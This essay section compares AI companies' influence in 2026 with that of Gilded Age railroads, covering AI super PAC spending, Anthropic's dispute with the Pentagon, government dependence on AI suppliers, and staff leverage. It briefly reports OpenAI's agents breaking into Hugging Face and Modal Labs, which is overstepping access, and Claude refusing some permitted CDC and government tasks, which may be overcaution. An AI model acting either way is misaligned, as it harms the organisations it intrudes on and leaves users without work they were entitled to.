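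Automation therefore seems to narrow the gap in research and drafting while making it harder for ordinary people to show officials what they want, though neither effect is well measured. Congress has 535 voting members, and automation doesn't give them more time for meetings, so the people who can get meetings keep much of their advantage. Money also remains scarce, at least for everyone except the companies and their investors.

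### The 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state AI laws. Public First, founded a few months later by two former members of Congress, wants stricter safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

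The donors were mostly people and companies with money in AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's sister organization, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), though such a gift may free other money for them. The spending and results in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit.

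| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

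Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for the US House. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly less than the table's figures imply. That was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was not a front-runner when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and the attack raised his profile. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent $8 million without gaining an obvious ally.

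A campaign fund is a kind of armament, in Glaeser and Shleifer's terms. The company pays for it in advance, and officials who know it exists may give way before anyone uses it. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, and that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the group wanted to scare lawmakers away from regulation. If the threat worked, the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced, which would not show up in election results.

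Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had by then spent just $7.4 million on the general election while holding $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its most expensive late effort was to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

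### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. That gap may overstate how much better Leading the Future did, because many of its candidates had safe seats and some were already favorites when the money arrived. In May, it backed Julia Letlow for the Senate in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners in strongly Republican states, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

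Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97 percent chance of winning without any help and the other eight had an even chance. About 43 would then win on average if the network spent nothing, so the actual result of 41 wins with two races undecided would be no evidence that the money helped. A fair test would compare candidates who got money with similar candidates who did not, and the difference might be close to zero or negative.

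A strong year for one party also distorts the comparison. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Public First did better with its Democrats, but Democrats did well generally, so their victories cannot show that its money or its position on AI made the difference. Primaries are more informative because the candidates usually all belong to the same party and many voters know little about them. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future said it considered money more effective in primaries.

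Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee that candidate's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Money spent on safe seats can still buy access, which may be enough for a group that mostly wants Congress to leave things alone. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending would pay off once the new Congress took office, a prediction that will take a year or two to check.

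Few of the ads let voters judge the donors' real aim. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's first ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, did not mention AI directly. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and found the network promoting Gober as a "MAGA warrior" while praising McAdams for fighting MAGA. This resembles the Gilded Age elections that Wheeler described, which parties won on other issues. The tactic worked less well in 2026 because many voters had come to care about data centers.

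### Passes, retainers and corporate gifts

Railroads gave many officials free passes, and with them a small personal reason to be grateful. Congressional gift rules now forbid such direct favors. Retainers were worse, and in 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters showing that Standard Oil had paid Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio tens of thousands of dollars while he was in office. A senator cannot legally take such a retainer today, but can become a lobbyist two years after leaving office. The hope of a future job may influence some officials in a similar way, and lobbying reports do not record it.

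Direct corporate gifts in 1896 were much larger relative to the economy than AI money in 2026. McKinley's 1896 campaign raised at least $3.5 million, about 0.02 percent of the national economy, or roughly $7 billion today. Estimates of Standard Oil's share are usually $250,000, equivalent to about $500 million. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to a count that Stan cites. Elon Musk's personal spending of more than $445 million is closer to the old scale, though it went to much more than AI and had little effect in Texas.

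The Tillman Act still bars corporate gifts to federal candidates, but court decisions since 2010 have let corporations and rich individuals spend without limit through independent groups. Donors' names usually become public, an improvement on 1896, but the details can be hard to follow. Bot Mutiny, citing the same *Intercept* analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

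A more important difference is that the AI industry is divided. Glaeser and Shleifer note that when two equally rich opponents try to influence an official, the official can auction the decision, so the price of influence rises with the stakes. Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould bid against each other for New York legislators during their fight over the Erie Railroad. The bidding in the Bores primary was similar, but it was legal and took place in front of voters. A trust would have ended such bidding by putting both sides' money under one board.

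As long as Anthropic and the investors behind OpenAI disagree about regulation, neither side can cheaply buy the rules it wants. But both sides favor the growth of AI, and the companies may want many of the same things from Washington, such as electricity for data centers and permission to share information without breaking antitrust law. No company of similar wealth is spending against them on those subjects. Opposition to data centers came mostly from local voters, who won almost all their ballot measures with far less money.

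## When the government depends on the company

A company can influence a government that cannot work without its product, even if it has no lobbyists. The Supreme Court could dissolve Northern Securities, a railroad holding company, partly because the trains would keep running. A government that used one company's AI model to analyze intelligence would have more to lose by punishing that company.

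### How to measure dependence

A government depends more on a supplier when there are few adequate substitutes, when switching is slow and expensive, and when the state can't do the work itself. If a supplier threatens to stop work unless it gets a concession, refusing costs the government C + vT, where C is the cost of switching, T is the number of months switching takes, and v is the loss for each month without the service. With a switching cost of $60 million, a seven-month wait and a loss of $20 million a month, refusing would cost $200 million, so the supplier could demand concessions worth nearly that much. A rival that could take over in one month would cut the cost of refusing to $80 million. If every supplier refused at once, T would be the time the state needs to build the service itself, which may be years.

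### Railroads, Morgan and armor plate

By the 1880s the Post Office sent most long-distance mail by train, and the Army needed trains to move troops across the West. Large cities usually had several competing lines, but many towns had only one. Congress had secured some protection while the railroads still needed its help, by requiring companies that took federal land to carry troops and mail at reduced rates.

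In December 1917, with the country at war and freight cars stuck in eastern rail yards, President Wilson took over the railroads under a law passed the year before. The government ran most of the network as one system until March 1920, when it returned the railroads to their owners. The takeover worked because the crews and most of the managers stayed. But Congress had guaranteed the owners their average income from the three years before the takeover, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion.

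The Treasury's dependence on the banker J. P. Morgan was briefer and more acute. The government had promised to exchange paper money for gold, and by early February 1895 its gold reserve had fallen to less than half the customary $100 million. Morgan and August Belmont Jr., who represented the Rothschild banks, supplied about $65 million in gold in exchange for government bonds. They paid $104.50 per $100 of face value and soon sold the bonds to the public at $112.25. A year later the Treasury offered $100 million of bonds directly to the public and received bids for more than five times that amount. The Treasury could have done without Morgan in 1895 if it had had a few more weeks.

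In the panic of 1907, the Treasury put about $25 million into New York banks, but Morgan and his associates largely decided which institutions to save. U.S. Steel, which Morgan had helped create, offered to buy a competitor, Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad. Its executives met Theodore Roosevelt on November 4, before the stock exchange opened, and told him the purchase would stop the panic from spreading. He said he would not object. The Taft administration later cited the purchase in an antitrust suit against U.S. Steel, which the company won in 1920. In 1913, six years after the panic and 18 years after the gold crisis, Congress created the Federal Reserve, a central bank that could lend in a panic, so that no later president would need a private banker in the same way.

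In 1913 the only three American makers of heavy armor plate submitted identical bids to the Navy for a battleship's armor. Congress responded in 1916 with $11 million for a government armor plant in West Virginia, which made little armor before the Navy closed it in the early 1920s. Like the Federal Reserve, the plant was meant to let the government do the work itself.

### What now runs on company models

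Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to have its tools in agencies that do classified work, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprinted BBC investigation. Most of that work went through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the defense contractor Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets. Officials also used Maven to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

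Civilian agencies use the same companies' models for office work, drafting and research. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude at $1 for the first year. The Food and Drug Administration had already built an assistant for its reviewers on Claude. Agencies can run into limits that a company sets for ordinary customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

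Regulators use the products of companies they regulate. The GSA offers were open to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce antitrust law against AI companies. The $1 price somewhat resembles the free passes that railroads gave officials, although it benefits an agency's budget rather than an official personally. The European Commission enforces the AI Act against OpenAI, and its research center built a tool that gives staff access to OpenAI's models. The tool also offers open-weight models that run on the Commission's own computers, so staff could drop OpenAI fairly easily. None of this shows that a regulator has gone easy on a supplier.

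### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how hard it is to drop a supplier. The basic facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military's version, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the public one and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. Its contract terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

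In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that a private vendor should not decide how the military uses something it has bought.

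Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were in tension, since one implied that the company was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Amodei refused on February 26. About an hour before the deadline the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

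The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In explaining its decision, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

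| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
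| Effect | A permanent injunction against the designation and related measures | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Officials conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, according to Mondaq (2026). They also dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov once it was running in a military system. The Pentagon undermined its own case when Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a day after the designation became final to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

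In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law without rejecting Lin's reasoning about the other law. The 2018 law's broader wording let them find a risk without any hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. It was enough for the judges that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

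On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

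Michael repeated the accusation on television on November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The shares were falling toward their offer price that morning, but they had begun to fall the day before, so his remarks cannot explain the whole drop.

### How long it took to remove Claude

Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing Claude. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, which MeriTalk confirmed separately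 in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than planned.

Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago," but several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September for intelligence and for operations against Iran. The people who spoke to the BBC may have meant systems other than Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that these models are not "plug and play."

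OpenAI, Google and xAI signed contracts to fill the gap. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in calling the switch a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. That official mostly blamed the restrictions on government software, which, for example, kept users from building AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

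Some contractors also had to certify that they did not use Claude and rebuild the software they used for proposals, code and document review, according to Mondaq. The GSA withdrew Anthropic from its purchasing lists, and civilian agencies began dropping Claude, although Lin's ruling later removed the legal basis for much of this.

The seven months are how long an orderly switch took. The government required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while barring contractors from using it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another vendor. The Pentagon therefore lost little service, and v in the formula stayed near zero. A supplier that wanted to hurt the government would try to leave suddenly, but that would be hard for a company in Anthropic's position, since Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov once the model was running in a military system. It could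 refuse to provide updates and new models, and the installed copy would slowly become outdated.

### Who had power over whom

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei's team that many vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, and within months three of them had taken over the work. The only railroad in a western county had a stronger position than Anthropic did. As long as AI companies compete, that competition protects the government from any one of them.

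The Pentagon still depends on the frontier companies as a group. It replaced one with three others, and it has no model of its own that could do the same work. Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because another company might have fallen behind the frontier. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. If all the leading companies had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, he would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to take control of a company.

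The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. This is a reasonable concern for anyone worried about corporate power over the state. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it supports reducing dependence on all these companies and does not explain why Anthropic deserved a special penalty.

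The case also shows how a government can pressure a company that relies on it. The contract gave the government little leverage because one year of it was worth at most $100 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on doing business with military contractors gave it much more because it threatened commercial customers, and Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic could afford to refuse, and its sales grew enormously during the dispute. A smaller company, or one with more government revenue, might have given in without the public ever learning what it agreed to.

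So the dispute is only partly reassuring about checks on AI companies. Federal officials were willing to act against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they did so because it limited surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Congress did not vote on either issue. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it is in their interest to stay on good terms with the president. By late September Trump was meeting Amodei at the White House and calling him "great," while the Pentagon was still removing his company's product. A company that owes its position to the president's favor is unlikely to face the kind of correction Roosevelt imposed on the railroads.

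### Relying on a company's judgment

A government can manage its dependence on a tool more easily than its dependence on judgment. A postmaster who relied on a railroad could still see whether the mail had arrived. An officer who receives a list of possible targets from a model has to check the images to know whether the list is right, which takes time and skill. If officials stop checking the images themselves, they may lose the ability to notice when the model is wrong or when its maker has changed it.

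One Pentagon official told Vincent that staff must run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is meant to teach people to use AI, and it might succeed, but it could also leave fewer people able to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22 percent afterward. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the decline, and nobody has yet done comparable research on intelligence analysts or regulators.

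Officials can miss errors even without losing any skill. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000. The department had not noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the false references, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

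*The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), claims that agencies increasingly rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the law on judicial review still assumes that a human official made the decision and can explain it. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this happens. But the difficulty came up in the Anthropic case at the May hearing, where Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other such models, so the Pentagon has the same difficulty with the models replacing Claude.

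Suppliers can also influence the government's judgment by advising it directly. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology, and made Musk and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey two of its leaders. Anduril makes weapons, and Musk's xAI supplies Grok to the Pentagon. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's closed meetings, and on November 23 a judge called its work "entirely opaque," according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Congress may also find it harder to learn what suppliers do, because Trump has told federal contractors to work with the White House on lawmakers' requests for information, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

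### Whether AI differs from the railroads

| Supplier | Substitutes | Time to switch | Could the state do the work itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Several between big cities, often none elsewhere | Years, where a new line was needed | Yes, from 1917 to 1920, with the companies' own staff |
| Morgan in a panic | Very few | Longer than the Treasury had | Not until the Federal Reserve opened in 1914 |
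| Anthropic in 2026 | At least three | A little over seven months | Not at the same quality |
| All frontier AI companies together | None of equal quality | Unknown, probably years | Not at present |

The table gives mixed evidence on whether governments depend more on AI companies than they did on railroads. Anthropic was much easier to replace than a town's only railroad, but the AI industry as a whole would be harder to replace. Wilson could take over the railroads' tracks and locomotives and keep the crews. A president who used the Defense Production Act on an AI company could perhaps obtain its current model, but better models would depend on a few thousand researchers who could resign and easily find other work.

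Government reliance on a company's judgment isn't entirely new either. Early rate regulators had to rely heavily on the railroads' own accounts to learn what it cost to run them. The Hepburn Act let the Interstate Commerce Commission dictate how railroads kept their books, and in 1913 Congress told it to value all railroad property itself, which took most of the next two decades. Roosevelt had even less information in 1907, when he had to decide within hours whether to believe U.S. Steel.

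In those cases the government could hire accountants and bank examiners whose skills did not come from the companies. An agency that uses one model to check another's work still depends on the same small industry. Using a rival company's model helps, but less than one might hope. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. This dependence is the best argument that AI differs from the railroads, but the argument is weaker if agencies keep enough people who can do the work without a model.

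### Proposals for public AI

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued in 2024 that the US government should build its own AI capacity, partly for national security. They proposed publicly owned computing and government staff able to develop models, so that agencies would not depend on a few contractors. Smaller public efforts are under way. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model trained on public computers. California passed a law that month to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot that gives researchers access to computing and models, much of it donated by companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

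None of these comes close to the frontier, and a government that wanted to match it would need many billions of dollars and would have to compete for researchers on pay. It could instead settle for a model a year or two behind, which might handle most office work, and run it on government computers so that no company could cut off the service. Agencies could do this more cheaply with open-weight models, but many of the best are Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust those. A public team could also test commercial models and keep some of the skills that officials might otherwise lose. But a public alternative can arrive too late to matter, as the Navy's armor plant did.

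A capable public model would create another problem, because the government could use it without an outside company's consent. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent to use Claude for mass surveillance under the contract, and Anthropic's refusal brought the question before the courts and the public. With a public model, Congress would need to set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons itself.

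## What workers can withhold

Even a company that can refuse to supply a government depends on workers who could refuse to work. In the Gilded Age, workers stopped trains and mills across whole regions. An AI company's staff could in principle stop work on its next model.

### How to measure leverage

The formula for a government's dependence on a supplier also applies to a company's dependence on its staff. If n people stop work, their leverage is roughly vT, where v is now the company's monthly loss and T is the number of months it needs to replace them. Each worker's share of that leverage is vT/n.

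If a steel mill loses $2 million a month without its 4,000 workers and needs three months to replace them, their leverage is $6 million, or $1,500 each. If 200 researchers leave an AI company that would lose $100 million a month in future sales and need a year to rebuild the team, their leverage is $1.2 billion, or $6 million each. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small group can have more leverage than a large one. Workers also lose income while they hold out, so people with savings or another job waiting can use more of their leverage than people who need this week's pay.

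### Railroad and steel workers

American railroads employed about 750,000 people in 1890 and more than a million in 1900, or roughly one in every 29 American workers. U.S. Steel averaged about 168,000 employees in 1902. These workers could do enormous damage to their employers by acting together, but most were easy to replace one at a time.

| Year | Who stopped work | What the government did | Result |
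|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | About 100,000 railroad workers, after wage cuts | Governors sent militia and President Hayes sent federal troops | Some railroads withdrew the cuts, but most strikers went back without gains |
| 1892 | About 3,800 workers at Carnegie's steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania | The governor sent about 8,500 militiamen | The company hired replacements and broke the union |
| 1894 | Up to 250,000 railroad workers, in support of strikers at the Pullman sleeping-car company | A federal court issued an injunction and President Cleveland sent troops | The strike collapsed and its leader, Eugene Debs, went to jail |
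| 1902 | About 147,000 miners of anthracite, the coal that heated eastern cities | Roosevelt called both sides to the White House and planned to have the Army run the mines | A 10 percent raise and a shorter day, without recognition of the union |

In 1894 the strikers stopped much of the rail traffic west of Chicago, so v was very large, but the government kept T short. Attorney General Richard Olney, a former railroad lawyer, obtained a court order that forbade the union's leaders even to encourage the strike, and soldiers then got the trains moving. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in 1895, a few months after it had let the sugar trust keep its refineries.

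Smaller disputes over pay went better for workers. By the federal labor commissioner's count, strikes between 1881 and 1905 succeeded fully at almost half of the businesses they hit. But a strike that threatened the whole economy brought in the government, usually on the employer's side.

Labor therefore got much of its political influence from disorder and votes. In Pittsburgh in 1877, local militiamen sided with the strikers, and the governor had to bring in troops from Philadelphia. The troops killed about 20 people, and the crowd burned more than 100 locomotives. Many states responded by building armories, but fear of a repeat also gave politicians a reason to take labor's complaints seriously. In 1898, after the Pullman strike, Congress set up a system to mediate railroad disputes.

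The miners of 1902 did better partly because their strike lasted into October, when voters in eastern cities faced a winter without coal and Republican leaders feared the November elections. In 1916 four railroad unions threatened a national strike two months before a presidential election. President Wilson asked Congress to act, and within days it passed a law giving train crews an eight-hour day. The unions won because the country could not ignore a stoppage and because their members voted.

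### Shippers and farmers

Customers and suppliers could also withhold their business. In early 1872 several railroads secretly agreed with a group of refiners, including Rockefeller, to raise freight rates on oil and pay the refiners rebates, even on their competitors' shipments. When the plan leaked, oil producers in western Pennsylvania refused to sell to the group. Within weeks the railroads dropped the contracts, and the state legislature revoked the charter of the company behind the plan. But Rockefeller had meanwhile bought most of the competing refineries in Cleveland.

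Farmers who had only one railroad and lived on perishable crops could not keep their grain off the trains for long. But they could vote, and the Grange had more than 800,000 members at its peak in the 1870s. Merchants had money and organization. Edward Bacon, a Milwaukee grain dealer, brought commercial groups together in 1904 and 1905 to lobby for the law that became the Hepburn Act. When eastern railroads asked for higher rates in 1910, the lawyer Louis Brandeis represented the shippers and called witnesses who said better management could save the railroads $1 million a day. The Interstate Commerce Commission refused the increase.

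Large business customers could push for laws to regulate AI companies, but they have less reason to than grain dealers did with the railroads. A dealer served by only one railroad needed a law because he had no alternative, while a bank that dislikes Anthropic's prices can switch to OpenAI. The people who can withhold something tied to one place are mostly residents who oppose data centers.

### How few people AI companies need

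Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, around 3 percent as many as U.S. Steel had in 1902. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Google's parent and Meta had far more employees at the end of 2025, about 190,000 and 79,000 respectively, but only a small share of them develop frontier models.

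U.S. Steel sold about $3,300 of goods per employee in 1902, or roughly $125,000 in today's money. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $12.8 million a year per employee, a hundred times as much. Pay differs by a similar factor. The average U.S. Steel employee earned about $27,000 a year in today's money. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Most of that was salaries and share awards, and the value of the awards depends on OpenAI's own valuation.

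AI researchers are expensive because they are hard to find. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay series about AI and political power, gives three reasons why talent is hard to buy. It is scarce, people who lack talent in a field struggle to recognize it in others, and many of the best people care about things other than pay. AI companies also compete for the same few researchers. In 2026, OpenAI hired a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*).

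This makes T long and n small, but v starts low. A mill without workers stops producing the same day, while an AI company that lost its researchers would keep selling its existing models. Its sales would fall only as rivals released better models, although investors would react immediately.

Researchers can also start a competitor, which steelworkers could not do. Most of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which they left partly because they disagreed with its direction. They now control a company with higher reported revenue than OpenAI. But OpenAI did not slow down, and their departure probably sped up the AI race.

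### When AI staff have acted

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. No judge or soldier intervened, as they often had in Gilded Age strikes, and nobody in that era organized 90 percent of a large company's workforce so quickly.

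The episode is a poor precedent for people who want employees to check AI companies. The board existed to overrule the company's leaders when its mission required that, and the staff used their leverage to defeat it. The staff also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The law professor Eric Posner argues in *Eric Posner forsees a concentration of economic and corporate political power* that the employees were effectively trying to sell OpenAI to Microsoft, a merger that would have violated at least the spirit of antitrust law.

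Employers can weaken this kind of leverage by agreeing not to hire one another's workers, which makes those workers much easier to keep. Posner recalls that in 2010 several technology companies settled a Justice Department case that accused them of making such an agreement about software engineers. Steve Jobs of Apple had scolded Google's Eric Schmidt by email because Google recruiters were approaching Apple staff.

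Employees have also tried to limit what their companies do. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* explains that the signers wanted staff at each company to know where the others stood, so that the government could not play the companies off against each other. Both companies signed Pentagon contracts anyway. The 2026 letter was in some ways bolder because it joined employees of competing firms, but by then the contracts were worth more to the companies, and refusing them could have brought the same punishment Anthropic received.

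The largest action so far is "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. Its signers ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signers that day, all employees of companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the count passed 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324.

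The signers made no threats, and some were company leaders, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

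The letter shows that many insiders share the public's worries, and it gives legislators expert support that reformers had to find for themselves in 1887. It doesn't show that staff would withhold work from an employer who disagreed. Even if all 1,324 signers had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up less than one-seventh of those companies' employees.

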